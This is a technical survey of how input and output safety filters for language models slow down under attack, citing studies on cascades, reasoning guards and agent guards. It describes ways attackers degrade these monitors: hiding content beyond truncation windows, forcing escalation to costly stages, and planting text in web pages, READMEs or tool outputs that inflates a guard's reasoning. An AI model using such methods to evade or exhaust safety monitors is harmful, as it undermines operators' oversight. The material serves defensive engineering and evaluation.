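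In one test, a short passage that determined the right answer was placed at different positions in a longer document. When the passage fell entirely outside the window, Laya chose the right answer 26.4% of the time, about the same as random guessing (27.0%). Its confidence averaged 0.57 whether or not the passage was in the window. The software flags truncated texts, but the flag is the same when only irrelevant text is missing.

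Laya is not a guard model and the documents were synthetic, but the result should still apply to guards that truncate, because they can't classify text that has been cut off. Token inflation makes the problem worse. At one character per token, a 512-token window covers at most 512 characters, so a filter that truncates inputs to limit latency leaves more of an obfuscated message unchecked. The same is true of messages in languages that need more tokens for the same content. Petrov and colleagues calculated that a fixed window can hold less than a tenth as much content in Burmese or Dzongkha as in English.

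A guard can cover more of a long text by checking both ends. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard for model outputs that checks one window at the start of a long text and another at the end. Together, the windows cover about twice the 2,048-token maximum for the guard's training inputs, but the middle of a longer text still goes unchecked.

### Why the measured time often grows less

On short inputs, a classifier's running time usually grows more slowly than the number of tokens. When Petrov and colleagues timed RoBERTa, the Shan sentences had 18.8 times as many tokens as the English ones but took just under twice as long to process.

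To run a layer, a GPU starts a series of small programs, called kernels, and each start takes about the same time however little data the kernel processes. A short text also leaves most of the GPU's arithmetic units idle, so they can process extra tokens in almost no additional time.

*HaloGuard 2.0* reports that, on an otherwise idle Nvidia H100, its guard took 22.2 ms to process the next token of one response and 23.7 ms, about 7% longer, to process the next token of 64 responses at once. The paper attributes most of the time for a single response to starting GPU kernels.

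Khan and T found a similar pattern when they gave Laya longer windows. A single call took 87 ms for 512 tokens, 118 ms for 1,024, 117 ms for 2,048 and 315 ms for 4,096. From 512 to 2,048 tokens, the time rose by only a third, although the amount of arithmetic grew four- to fivefold. They timed each length once, on a GPU shared with other jobs, so the 1 ms difference between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens is not meaningful.

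Token count also affects the choice between scanning a document in short windows and making one long call. Scanning in 11 windows took 226 ms, while a single long call took 117 ms. The scan processed about 3,400 tokens (11 windows of 312), compared with at most 2,048 in the single call, and it also had the fixed overhead of 11 passes. For the released version of Laya, scanning was 7.8 percentage points more accurate than a single 2,048-token window. But a version that Khan and T had trained on long documents could make much better use of the long window.

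A busy service has little idle capacity to absorb token inflation. With eight texts at a time, each filling the window, Laya took 206 ms at 512 tokens and 2,971 ms at 4,096. Processing eight times as many tokens took 14 times as long, whereas the same increase made a single call only 3.6 times as long. A benchmark that sends one request at a time to an idle GPU can therefore greatly understate how much long inputs will slow a filter under load.

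### How one long text slows its neighbours

Servers process texts in batches to keep the GPU busy. The standard method stores a batch as a table with one row per text, so every row must have the same length. The server fills the shorter rows with padding tokens, and the model does nearly the same arithmetic on padding as on real text.

Suppose a batch contains seven messages of 100 tokens and one of 2,000. Together they have 2,700 real tokens, but after padding the model processes 16,000, almost six times as many. All eight verdicts arrive when the batch finishes, so the seven short messages take as long as the long one. If Laya's window were 4,096 tokens, one text that filled it could make seven short ones wait for about three seconds.

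Grouping texts of similar length reduces padding. Some serving software avoids padding entirely by joining the texts end to end and tracking where each one starts. Short texts in a batch may still have to wait while the model processes the long one, but they no longer add thousands of padding tokens to the work. Fixed windows also limit padding, since no row can be longer than the window.

### How large the slowdown can get

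Gu and colleagues use "intermediate-work amplification" for attacks that make an internal stage process more items than a comparable benign input would. Token inflation fits this description, but in a single-pass classifier it has a firm limit. Many current tokenisers work on bytes and can't produce more tokens than the text has bytes. Unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation take one byte each. If ordinary English averages four characters per token, altered text of the same length that uses only these characters can have at most four times as many tokens.

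A filter that scans windows in sequence therefore slows down by a factor of about four. A classifier that processes the whole text in one pass can slow down somewhat more. With a width of 768, going from 2,048 tokens to a limit of 8,192 multiplies the arithmetic by 7.7. Zychlinski and Kainan's cipher example has 2.3 times as many tokens, well below the maximum of four.

The limit is higher for other characters, which take two to four bytes each. A message of 2,000 such characters could become 8,000 tokens and fill 16 windows, whereas an English message of the same length fills one. A single pass over 8,000 tokens would take about 40 times as much arithmetic as a pass over 500. These are upper bounds, and a tokeniser that suits the script will stay far below them.

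The length of a text can matter more than how it splits into tokens. At four characters per token, an ordinary English document of 100,000 characters fills 49 windows, and the larger Prompt Guard model would take 4.5 seconds to process them one after another. At one character per token, a text of the same length fills 196 windows and would take 18 seconds. Token inflation therefore makes classification four times slower, but the ordinary document already takes 49 times as long as a 2,000-character message.

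## Filters that check an input more than once

Some filters use a cascade, in which a fast check runs on every input and passes only the doubtful ones to a slower model. This makes filtering much faster on average, but how much checking an input gets now depends on its text.

Checking inputs in stages is an older idea than language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to an object detector that Viola and Jones published in 2001, whose fast first layer rejected most negative examples and left only ambiguous cases for heavier computation. The paper also lists recent studies in which probes on a model's activations screen inputs for a language-model classifier that needs more computation. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2026) describes a similar system at the delivery company DoorDash, where fast internal models handle the obvious chat messages and a language model scores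 the nuanced ones. DoorDash had previously relied on language models alone, which cost more.

### The average cost of a cascade

Let $c_1$ be the cost of the cheap check, $c_2$ the cost of the expensive one, and $p$ the escalation rate, the share of inputs that the cheap check sends on. Every input incurs the first cost and a share $p$ also incurs the second, so

$$\text{mean cost} = c_1 + p\,c_2$$

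Suppose the fast check takes $c_1 = 20$ ms and the slow one $c_2 = 400$ ms. If 5% of inputs escalate, the mean latency is 40 ms, a tenth of what the slow check would take alone. At an escalation rate of 50% the mean is 220 ms. At 100% it is 420 ms, which is longer than running the slow check alone. In general, the fast check stops reducing the mean latency when the escalation rate $p$ reaches $1 - c_1/c_2$, which is 95% here.

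Operators usually measure $p$ on ordinary traffic, but an attacker's inputs may escalate at a different rate. Gu and colleagues warn in their survey that attackers can undo the compute savings of such adaptive systems by steering inputs onto the more compute-intensive path. Under sustained load, the system can even use more compute than one that treats every input alike.

An input that always escalates costs $c_1 + c_2$. Compared with the average benign input, its amplification is

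$$\frac{c_1 + c_2}{c_1 + p\,c_2}$$

In the example, the ratio is 420/40, or 10.5. If the fast check takes almost no time, the ratio approaches $1/p$. The cascades that save the most time on ordinary traffic can therefore slow down by the largest factor, even if their worst-case latency is low.

An attacker can raise mean latency with a small share of the traffic. If one input in ten comes from an attacker and always escalates, the overall escalation rate in the example rises from 5% to 14.5%, and mean latency rises from 40 to 78 ms, with no change in the number of requests.

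In the formula, $c_2$ should be the second stage's average running time on the inputs that escalate, which may differ from its time on a typical input. An encoded passage may raise both $p$ and $c_2$, because it can look more suspicious than plain prose and also contain more tokens. The second stage may also be a reasoning model, whose running time varies with how much text it generates.

### Gate AI: a fast median and a slow tail

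Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, describe their own detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks. About 90% of requests need only the first stage, and the other 10% go through a second analysis step. The median latency is 53 ms and the p90 is 60 ms, but the p95 is 571 ms and the p99 is 612 ms. The mean is 104 ms.

If the first stage takes about 53 ms, the second must add about 510 ms for the 10% of inputs that reach it, to give the reported mean of 104 ms (53 + 0.1 × 510 = 104). If every input went through both stages, the mean would be about 563 ms, or 612 ms if the reported p99 is used as the latency of a slow request. Full escalation would therefore take roughly 600 ms on average, between five and six times the reported mean, though this figure is calculated rather than measured.

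The same arithmetic shows how the mean and the median would respond to a rising escalation rate:

| Escalation rate | Mean | Median request |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (reported) | 104 ms | Fast |
| 30% | 206 ms | Fast |
| 60% | 359 ms | Slow |
| 100% | 563 ms | Slow |

The median stays near 53 ms until about half of all inputs escalate, then jumps. An operator who watches only the median could miss a tripling of the total work. The p90 gives an earlier warning because it would jump as soon as slightly more than 10% of inputs escalated.

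Goehausen and Sousa assembled these times from samples of each stage on warm machines and did not model queues under bursts of traffic. They left attackers who adapt to the detector for future work. The timings therefore show how much delay an escalation adds, but not how easily an attacker could cause one.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two cascades that protect Anthropic's Claude models from jailbreaks aimed at information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers check the prompt and then the answer as the model writes it, so they do more than an input filter, but the same cost formula applies.

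Both stages of the earlier cascade are fine-tuned language models. The first uses about a third as much compute as the second, and about 10% of traffic reaches the second. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per input, the cascade uses a mean of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of this, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. If all traffic reached the second stage, the mean would rise to 1.33 units, about three times the normal level and a third more than running the second stage alone.

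The production version replaces the first stage with a linear probe on the activations of the main model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe adds almost no computation because the main model has already produced the activations. Cunningham and colleagues ran this system in the background on a month of production traffic, starting 1 December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

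The new system's computing cost was 3.5% of the previous generation's, not 3.5% of the cost of running the main model. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the previous generation increased computing costs by 23.7%. If both figures refer to the same baseline, the new system increases them by a little under 1%.

The probe uses so little compute that nearly all of the filter's compute goes to the second stage and grows in proportion to the escalation rate. Raising that rate from 5.5% to 100% would multiply the filter's compute by about 18, but the total would still be only about 64% of what the previous generation used, and would add roughly 15% to the main model's compute. An operator could therefore, in principle, provide enough capacity for the worst case, but one with only enough second-stage capacity for ordinary traffic would run out.

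An attacker may not need much skill to reach the second stage of such a cascade, which takes more compute. For the earlier version, Cunningham and colleagues set the first-stage threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of examples from their internal attack tests. They could use such a sensitive threshold because a false alarm at this stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal. As a result, text that resembles a known attack will usually use the extra compute, even if the second stage then blocks it.

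### GateDrain: raising the escalation rate on purpose

*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when an attacker tries to make inputs escalate to a larger model. Gu is also the lead author of the survey cited above. The target system, EdgeBoost, classifies images using a small model on a local device, which takes 1.30 ms per image, and a larger model in the cloud, which takes 27.4 ms. It sends an image to the cloud if the small model's probabilities for its two most likely labels are too close together.

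The attacks made small changes to the images that reduced this gap. Their success depended on what the attacker knew:

| Attacker | Escalated before | Escalated after |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the small model fully | 46.3% | 99.9% |
| Sees only whether an image escalates | 46.3% | 88.5% |
| Reuses one alteration for every image | 45.85% | 78.75% |
| Works from a different small model | 46.3% | 69.4% |

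Under the strongest attack, the mean computing time is 1.30 + 0.999 × 27.4, or about 28.7 ms, compared with 13.9 ms without an attack. The increase is only about twofold because nearly half of the ordinary images already escalate.

The delay for other users could grow much more. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues simulated a system that receives 50 requests a second, half of them from attackers, and sends only the escalated ones to a shared cloud server. The total number of requests stayed the same, but the attack caused more of them to be escalated, which took the server from 63% of its capacity to 100%. The p99 latency for benign requests that reached the cloud rose more than tenfold, from 166 ms to 1,737 ms.

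That factor depends heavily on the set-up. With other arrival patterns at the same load, it ranged from 2.26 to 12.8, mostly because the normal p99 varied from 133 to 757 ms while the p99 under attack stayed between 1.6 and 1.8 seconds. At lighter loads of 40 and 30 requests a second, the factor fell to 2.66 and 1.60. The simulation used measured processing times but left out network delays, and its single server handled one image at a time. A service that processes requests in batches or adds servers under load could behave quite differently.

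Cleaning the images first did not prevent the attack. The researchers tried twelve settings of standard steps such as compression and blurring, but when the attacker took these into account, at least 99.8% of the attacker's images still escalated. Some settings also made the small model less sure about ordinary images, raising their escalation rate by up to 7.5 percentage points. For these reasons, the paper's defence is Bounded Escalation, a limit on admitted work.

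### How far the result carries over to text

The same formula applies here because it doesn't depend on what the checks examine. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues write that language-model cascades follow the same pattern of first trying a model that needs less compute. They don't claim that every such system is vulnerable, and their attack results come from a single family of image models.

The specific attack transfers less well to text. An attacker can change a pixel's value by a tiny amount and calculate whether raising or lowering it helps. Text has no equally small changes, and changing one character may alter the tokens or the meaning, so the 99.9% figure is a poor estimate of how often altered text would escalate.

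On the other hand, someone attacking a text filter can usually send any text, whereas the image attacker in the main experiments had to disguise a given picture. When Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues dropped that restriction, the attacker didn't need to alter any images, because 46% of the stored ones already escalated and an attacker who knew which ones could send only those. Text filters also give uncertain results on some unaltered text, including harmless text such as a chemistry student's question.

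The possible increase is also larger for text filters with low escalation rates. EdgeBoost's escalation rate could slightly more than double, from 46% to 100%, while Gate AI's could rise tenfold and that of the production Constitutional Classifiers eighteenfold. Rates would rise this much only if every input escalated. A filter that blocks obvious attacks at the first stage would stay further below its maximum rate than one that escalates them all.

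### Checking many altered copies

Two defences from 2023 check every input many times. SmoothLLM, by Robey, Wong and colleagues, makes $N$ randomly altered copies of a prompt, runs the main model on each and takes a majority vote on whether the answers show a jailbreak. It relies on some attack strings failing when a few characters change. The operator chooses $N$, so the number of runs doesn't grow with the length of the prompt, though each run takes longer on a longer prompt.

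Erase-and-check, by Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, removes tokens from a prompt and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. If an attacker has added up to $d$ tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. The method is therefore certain to block the prompt if the filter flags the original request.

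The number of checks depends on where the added tokens might be. If they can only be at the end, the method checks the full prompt, then checks it again with the last token removed, then the last two, and so on up to $d$, for a total of $d+1$ checks. If they form one block anywhere in a prompt of $n$ tokens, the method needs about $nd$ checks. If they can be scattered, the number of checks grows roughly as $n^d$.

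The passage that Zychlinski and Kainan encoded, which grew from 128 tokens to 294, shows what this means for obfuscated text:

| Tokens to remove | Checks for 128 tokens | Checks for 294 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 at the end | 21 | 21 |
| Up to 20 in one block anywhere | 2,371 | 5,691 |
| Up to 3 anywhere | 349,633 | about 4.2 million |

Even if each check took only 1 ms, the checks in the middle row would take 2.4 seconds for the plain text and 5.7 seconds for the encoded text. Running the checks in batches shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of texts to process. More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm on a harmless prompt.

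The newer classifiers described so far mostly rely on training with examples of attacks instead. They run once on each text or window, and in a cascade a second model checks doubtful cases. This approach requires far less computation than erase-and-check but doesn't provide its guarantee.

A filter that runs several checks in sequence can stop as soon as one of them finds an attack. Erase-and-check has to check every version of a harmless prompt but may need to check only a few versions of a harmful one, so users who send harmless prompts can wait longest.

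### When attacks are cheaper than honest requests

Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) measured such a case in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*. They used NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from Nvidia, to protect a language model that analyses security alerts. A language-model check reads the input, the main model answers, and another check reads the answer. A request that fails the first check never reaches the main model.

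Blocked inputs took about 0.5 seconds, and those that passed all three steps took 10 to 15 seconds. The first check caught 189 of 200 attacks, while 999 of 1,000 harmless log lines went through all three steps. The first check also caught 49 of the 50 obfuscated attacks, so obfuscation usually made a request faster.

The long wait includes the main model's own answer as well as the filter's checks. Three calls as short as the first check would take about 1.5 seconds, so most of the time must come from the later steps. The absolute times also depend on the setup, a 14-billion-parameter model running on a single Apple M4 Max computer.

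This arrangement is slow but predictable. Ordinary requests already take the longest route, so an attacker can't add steps, although longer inputs and answers can still add time within each step. An operator with enough capacity for ordinary traffic also has enough for the longest route, whereas the operator of a cascade may have enough only for the usual mix of short and long routes.

To reduce the wait, Koutidis and colleagues first added a simple pattern check for the four kinds of obfuscation in their test set. It caught all 50 obfuscated attacks without any model calls, as it was designed to do. But most requests were harmless and still needed three calls, so the median time fell only from 14.14 to 14.11 seconds.

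Next they put a small general-purpose model with three billion parameters in front of the full system, and sent on only the inputs it classified as malicious. The average fell to 1.15 calls per request and the median time to 0.18 seconds, but the share of attacks caught fell from 94.5% to 58.0%. When they instead sent on the inputs it classified as harmless, the share recovered to 95.0%. The average rose to 3.64 calls, more than the three that a passing request needs without the small model, because most inputs are harmless and nearly all of them now went through the full system as well.

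They conclude that a cascade always gives up some detection for speed. Cunningham and colleagues' results suggest that whether it does depends on the first stage. Their earlier cascade used a first stage trained for the task, and testers found 0.00878 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, compared with 0.00885 for the single large classifier it replaced. The second-stage model was also newer, which may have helped. Still, about 90% of traffic never reached that model, so a well-trained check that uses little compute can evidently clear most inputs without letting many more attacks through.

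## Filters that write out their reasoning

The slower stage of a cascade is often a generative guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Its running time depends mostly on how many tokens it writes, and even a short input can produce a long answer.

### One step per written token

A generative guard reads the whole input in one pass but needs a separate decode step for each token it writes. If reading the input takes $T_{\text{read}}$ and each written token takes $t$, a check that writes $N$ tokens takes

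$$T = T_{\text{read}} + N\,t$$

*REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed several 8-billion-parameter guards on batches of eight inputs. Llama Guard 3 wrote about three tokens per check and took 29 ms. GuardReasoner, which writes its reasoning first, wrote 285 tokens and took 792 ms. The difference is about 2.7 ms for each extra token.

*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes ARBITER, a guard that writes the case for a harmless reading of a prompt, then the case for a harmful one, and weighs the two. On 500 prompts, ARBITER took 0.664 seconds per prompt on one Nvidia H100, about ten times as long as a version without written reasoning (0.067 seconds). The paper also cites earlier measurements in which unrestricted reasoning added 171% to a guard's latency, while one-sentence reasoning added 35%.

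Whether a generative guard stops writing at a given point depends on everything it has read and written so far, including the text under review. The length of the input limits how many tokens a classifier reads, but not how many a generative guard writes. The only firm limits are the operator's cap on output and the maximum length of text the model can handle.

### Why developers accept the wait

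In October 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning guards, called gpt-oss-safeguard, that anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that each guard takes a policy the developer has written in plain language, together with the text to check, and returns a verdict and its reasoning. A gaming forum, for example, could write a policy on posts about cheating. To do the same with a traditional classifier, the forum would need thousands of labelled posts and have to retrain the classifier whenever the policy changed.

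OpenAI has found this approach especially useful for new kinds of harm, nuanced subjects, risks with few labelled examples, and cases where accurate labels with an explanation matter more than latency. OpenAI uses small classifiers to select which texts a similar internal model, Safety Reasoner, should check. In some cases Safety Reasoner runs asynchronously, so the user doesn't have to wait and OpenAI intervenes afterwards if necessary. Asynchronous checking doesn't work for agents whose actions can't be undone. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total compute.

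OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* describes three levels of reasoning effort: low, medium (the default) and high. Lower effort gives faster answers on simple cases. The guide advises developers to "ideally not cap the maximum output tokens" and to choose low effort if they want to limit reasoning time. Leaving the output uncapped makes sense for accuracy, since a cap could cut off the model's reasoning. But the effort setting only changes how much the model tends to write, so an operator who follows this advice has no fixed limit on how long a check can take.

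Developers can also choose the smaller of the two models. According to OpenAI's model card for *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, that model has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active, while the smaller *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* has 21 billion, of which 3.6 billion are active. The smaller model is nearly as accurate. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), each model had to classify texts under several policies at once, and an answer counted only if it was right for all of them. The larger model succeeded on 46.3% of texts and the smaller on 43.6%. The report gives no response times. It warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than either model.

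Writing out reasons does not clearly improve a guard's judgement. Liu and colleagues tested this by further training existing GuardReasoner models either to output only labels or to keep writing reasons first. They measured accuracy with F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed harmful texts and false alarms. Writing reasons raised the mean F1 by 0.7 points in the largest model and 0.5 in the smallest, but lowered it by 0.2 in the middle one. All the models had already learned from written reasons, so those later trained only on labels may have kept some of the benefit. Still, the gain is small for a check that takes more than ten times as long.

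### Eight guards under attack

*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the main direct evidence that outsiders can slow these guards. The paper covers guards for agents. These guards read the user's task, the content the agent has fetched and the action it proposes next, so anyone who controls a web page or file that the agent opens can add text that the guard will read.

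Zhou and colleagues tested eight models as guards on three sets of agent tasks, with two versions of the attack. In each of the 48 combinations, they compared the length of the guard's reasoning under attack with its length on a harmless text of the same size. The attacks made the reasoning 13 to 63 times as long. The lengths for harmless text below are calculated from their results.

| Guard | Ordinary reasoning (characters) | Longest under attack (characters) | Range of factors |
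|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 1,300 | 80,803 | 40–63 |
| TS-Guard-8B | about 1,000 | 47,736 | 40–50 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | about 1,500 | 56,117 | 13–34 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | about 2,100 | 61,981 | 17–28 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | about 20,000 | 521,697 | 19–26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | about 800 | 19,987 | 17–24 |
| GLM-4.7 | about 1,600 | 38,644 | 15–24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 1,200 | 28,872 | 18–24 |

The factor alone is a poor guide to how long a check takes. Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-4o-mini have similar factors, but Qwen's ordinary reasoning is about as long as GPT-4o-mini's longest reasoning under attack, so checks with Qwen would be slow even without an attacker.

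The factors also depend on the output limit. In 20 of the 48 combinations, the guard repeated itself more than ten times and, according to Zhou and colleagues, would have continued indefinitely without a limit, so a lower limit would have given a lower factor. Zhou and colleagues call the results token amplification, but they counted characters, which only roughly track the number of decode steps.

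Zhou and colleagues tuned their inputs on TS-Guard-8B, so its result needs separate treatment. Results from the other seven guards show that the effect carries over to guards the attacker has not studied. Changing the guard's instructions made little difference. With two other prompt templates, the three guards they tested still wrote between 35,000 and 82,000 characters.

For comparison, Zhou and colleagues tried six earlier methods of slowing language models, which made the reasoning only 1.11 to 1.20 times as long. They tested them on only one guard, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and because the code for two of the methods was not public, they could reproduce those two only in part. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini both date from 2024, so results on them may not hold for current models from the same companies.

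The study shows that outside text can greatly lengthen a guard's reasoning, but it did not test whether obfuscation, such as odd spacing or an encoding, has the same effect.

### Four agent systems

Zhou and colleagues also attacked guards inside four working agent systems. They report peak latency factors of 18 to 148, but two of the four, 18 and 36, are based on token counts instead of time.

| System | Average increase | Peak increase |
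|---|---|---|
| Web agent | 27.6 times the latency | 131 times the latency |
| Group of cooperating agents | 1.6 to 10.3 times the latency | 148 times the latency |
| Coding agent | 5.5 to 25.9 times the tokens | 36 times the tokens |
| Desktop agent | 14.4 times the latency | 18 times the tokens |

Over the web agent's ten shopping tasks, the attack raised the guard's average time per step from 1.28 to 35.28 seconds. One task, a checkout, accounted for more than half of the tokens the guard used under attack. The other nine used about 16,000 tokens each, roughly 20 times the ordinary average. Because there were only ten tasks, the checkout raised the overall figure to 39 times.

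In the group of cooperating agents, a guard built with NeMo Guardrails checked the messages that agents passed to one another. The slowest check took 731 seconds, compared with about five seconds normally, and checks like this also delayed other agents that shared the guard. But most increases were far smaller, and they depended on where the adversarial text entered the system:

| Where the text entered | Average increase in tokens | Largest increase in tokens |
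|---|---|---|
| Output of a tool | 9.7 times | 115.8 times |
| Message from another agent | 7.2 times | 115.2 times |
| Shared memory | 4.3 times | 40.3 times |
| Text typed by the user | 1.6 times | 4.1 times |

These results suggest that a filter on a chatbot's user messages is at less risk than one that checks web pages and files for an agent. But they come from 25 tasks and one guard model, and Zhou and colleagues designed the attack for content that agents fetch. An attack designed for typed messages might work better. The increase also varied by subject, averaging 12.3 times for healthcare tasks and 1.3 times for legal ones.

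The coding agent, OpenHands, has no separate guard. The model that writes each action also rates its risk, so any file it has read can affect later ratings. Adversarial text in a project's README multiplied the number of reasoning tokens by 25.9 on average, compared with 11.9 for a configuration file and 5.5 for code comments. Zhou and colleagues say they used 20 tasks, but their results table lists only three for each location.

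They estimate the README text would raise the total guard time for one coding task from 138 seconds to over 59 minutes. This is the ordinary time multiplied by 25.9, which assumes time grows in proportion to reasoning tokens. The ordinary check takes 9.2 seconds but writes only about 84 reasoning tokens, so much of its time probably goes to other work, and the real increase may be considerably smaller.

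### A guard trained to answer briefly

The desktop agent used ShieldAgent, a seven-billion-parameter guard that runs three checks on every action. Its developers trained it to write a short analysis and then a verdict, about 170 tokens per check. According to Zhou and colleagues, this training made it resistant to attacks that used only adversarial text. They got the 18-fold increase only by overriding its trained stopping behaviour, so that it kept writing past its normal end.

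An attacker who controls only a document can't normally do this, and the study's threat model assumes the attacker can't change how the operator runs the guard. It is therefore better to read the result as a warning about badly configured serving software. Two of the three checks stopped only when they reached the output limit of 4,096 tokens. A limit of 1,000 tokens per check would have capped their combined output at 3,000, about six times the normal amount.

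### Pre-filters and more capable guards

A pre-filter might catch these inputs before they reach the guard. Zhou and colleagues tried a small classifier that detects prompt injection. It gave their inputs a probability below 0.001 of being an attack, compared with 1.0 for classic injections. But they tested only this classifier, and it wasn't built to detect slow inputs. One trained on examples of slow inputs might do better, although attackers could then adapt to it.

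Zhou and colleagues also argue that more capable guards are affected more, because they follow instructions more faithfully and so write longer reasoning. Their results don't clearly support this. TS-Guard-8B, a small model, was one of the two most affected in the test of eight guards, though the tuning may explain that. Gemini 3 Flash had nearly the same factors as the older GPT-4o-mini.

The web attack increased latency by a factor of 27.6 for GPT-4o-mini, 6.9 for DeepSeek-R1 and 2.8 for Qwen3.5-9B. The last two are reasoning models, and the researchers had tuned the attack on Qwen3.5-9B. They conclude that a model's readiness to follow instructions matters more than how deeply it reasons.

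The lower factors may be partly due to longer reasoning about ordinary text. A model that already writes 20,000 characters about a harmless text can reach a high total even with a small factor, so operators should compare guards by their longest measured times as well as their factors.

There is no obvious reason why a more capable guard must write more. ShieldAgent's short answers came from its training, and a stronger model could be trained the same way. Zhou and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired behaviour, to make guards less susceptible, but they did not test it. They also did not test gpt-oss-safeguard, so it is unknown whether its low-effort setting would help.

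### Reasoning without writing

Several guards from 2026 still reason but write out almost none of their reasoning. A language model represents the text it has processed as lists of numbers called hidden states. Normally it uses the latest hidden state to choose a token, then takes that token as its next input. In latent reasoning, it takes the hidden state itself as the next input. Each step still requires a pass through the model, but the model can learn to do in a few steps what would otherwise take hundreds of written tokens.

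Liu and colleagues built RealGuard from GuardReasoner, replacing its written reasons with latent updates over three stages of training. After each update, the model computes the probability that its reasoning is complete. It stops when this probability exceeds 0.7, or after six updates, and then writes its labels. The table compares RealGuard with other guards of the same size.

| Guard (8 billion parameters) | Time to verdict | Reasoning before verdict | Mean F1 | Extra time for explanation |
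|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | 792 ms | 269 tokens | 83.95 | None |
| ThinkGuard | 38 ms | None | 78.55 | 1,453 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (lenient setting) | 64 ms | None | 84.50 | No explanation |
| RealGuard | 57 ms | 1.6 latent updates | 84.91 | 245 ms |

RealGuard was about 14 times as fast as GuardReasoner and slightly more accurate. Most of the speed comes from not writing out its reasoning. Qwen3Guard, which writes only labels, was almost as fast and accurate as RealGuard. ThinkGuard gives its verdict first and explains it afterwards if asked, so the explanation can't improve the verdict.

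RealGuard's advantage over GuardReasoner disappears on harder inputs. On 3,095 adversarial prompts, the eight-billion-parameter RealGuard scored 92.6 and GuardReasoner 93.6. The smallest RealGuard scored 2.8 points lower than its GuardReasoner counterpart, and the mid-sized models scored about the same.

Liu and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could slow RealGuard, but its design limits how much the reasoning can grow. Going from the average of 1.6 updates to the maximum of six would add about 12 ms, if an update takes as long as a written token. The labels could add much more delay. They normally take about 15 tokens, but the software allows up to 2,048, which would take more than five seconds at the same speed. An operator would need to set a much lower limit on label tokens to get the full benefit of the design.

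A guard can also use the same amount of latent reasoning for every input. CoLaGuard, which Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) describe in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, always makes six updates. It matched GuardReasoner's accuracy and ran 12.9 times as fast. In Liu and colleagues' tests, CoLaGuard took 59 ms, only 2 ms longer than RealGuard, so an operator who prefers a fixed number of updates loses very little speed on ordinary inputs.

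LR-Guard, described by Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, removes the separate updates. It adds 32 special tokens to the end of every input: eight for the harmless reading, eight for the harmful one and 16 for the comparison. The model processes these tokens in the same pass as the text. LR-Guard learned from ARBITER and scored higher than it in six of nine comparisons, though the two never differed by more than 1.5 points.

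LR-Guard was 19.4 times as fast as ARBITER on single inputs and 10.9 times as fast in batches of 50. The gap narrows because inputs in a batch share the time each decode step takes, which helps most when there are many steps. LR-Guard still writes a verdict and, for unsafe prompts, lists the phrases that make them unsafe. The list's length depends on the text, so the total time is not completely fixed.

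### What happens to the explanation

A latent-reasoning guard produces no written reasons for a reviewer to read, so RealGuard adds a second model, with one billion parameters, that writes a short explanation on request. A larger language model judged 87.7% of the explanations for the eight-billion-parameter guard acceptable, and human reviewers agreed with its judgements in 94.8% of the 386 cases they checked.

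These explanations may not show how the guard reached its verdict. When Liu and colleagues trained an explanation model on the text alone, without the guard's hidden states, the larger model still judged 83.8% of its explanations acceptable, so much of what makes an explanation convincing seems to come from the text itself. In one of their examples, the guard wrongly accepted an answer claiming that the heart drug digoxin is not fatal, and the explanation model fluently defended that verdict.

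Written reasoning isn't fully reliable evidence either. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it was asked to apply. Islam and colleagues note that written reasons may not match the process behind a decision. LR-Guard can reconstruct its teacher's style of reasoning on request, but only after the verdict.

The loss of flexibility may matter more to some developers. A gpt-oss-safeguard user can change the rules by editing a page of text, whereas RealGuard learned three fixed tasks: judging whether a request is harmful, whether a response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. Liu and colleagues leave testing on changing safety policies to future work, so a developer whose rules change often may still need a guard that writes out its reasoning.

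## How a few slow checks delay every user

A slow check can also delay everyone whose request arrives while the filter is busy. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a way to calculate how long they wait.

### The formula for the mean wait

The calculation uses three quantities. The arrival rate, $\lambda$, is the number of requests that reach the filter each second. The service time, $S$, is how long the filter works on one request, not counting any wait beforehand. Utilisation, $\rho$, is the share of time the filter is busy. It equals the arrival rate times the mean service time, $\lambda E[S]$. A filter that receives 8 requests a second and takes 50 ms for each has a utilisation of 40%.

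Above 100%, work arrives faster than the filter can do it, and the queue keeps growing. Below 100%, the Pollaczek-Khinchine formula gives the mean wait before a check starts:

$$W = \frac{\lambda E[S^2]}{2(1-\rho)}$$

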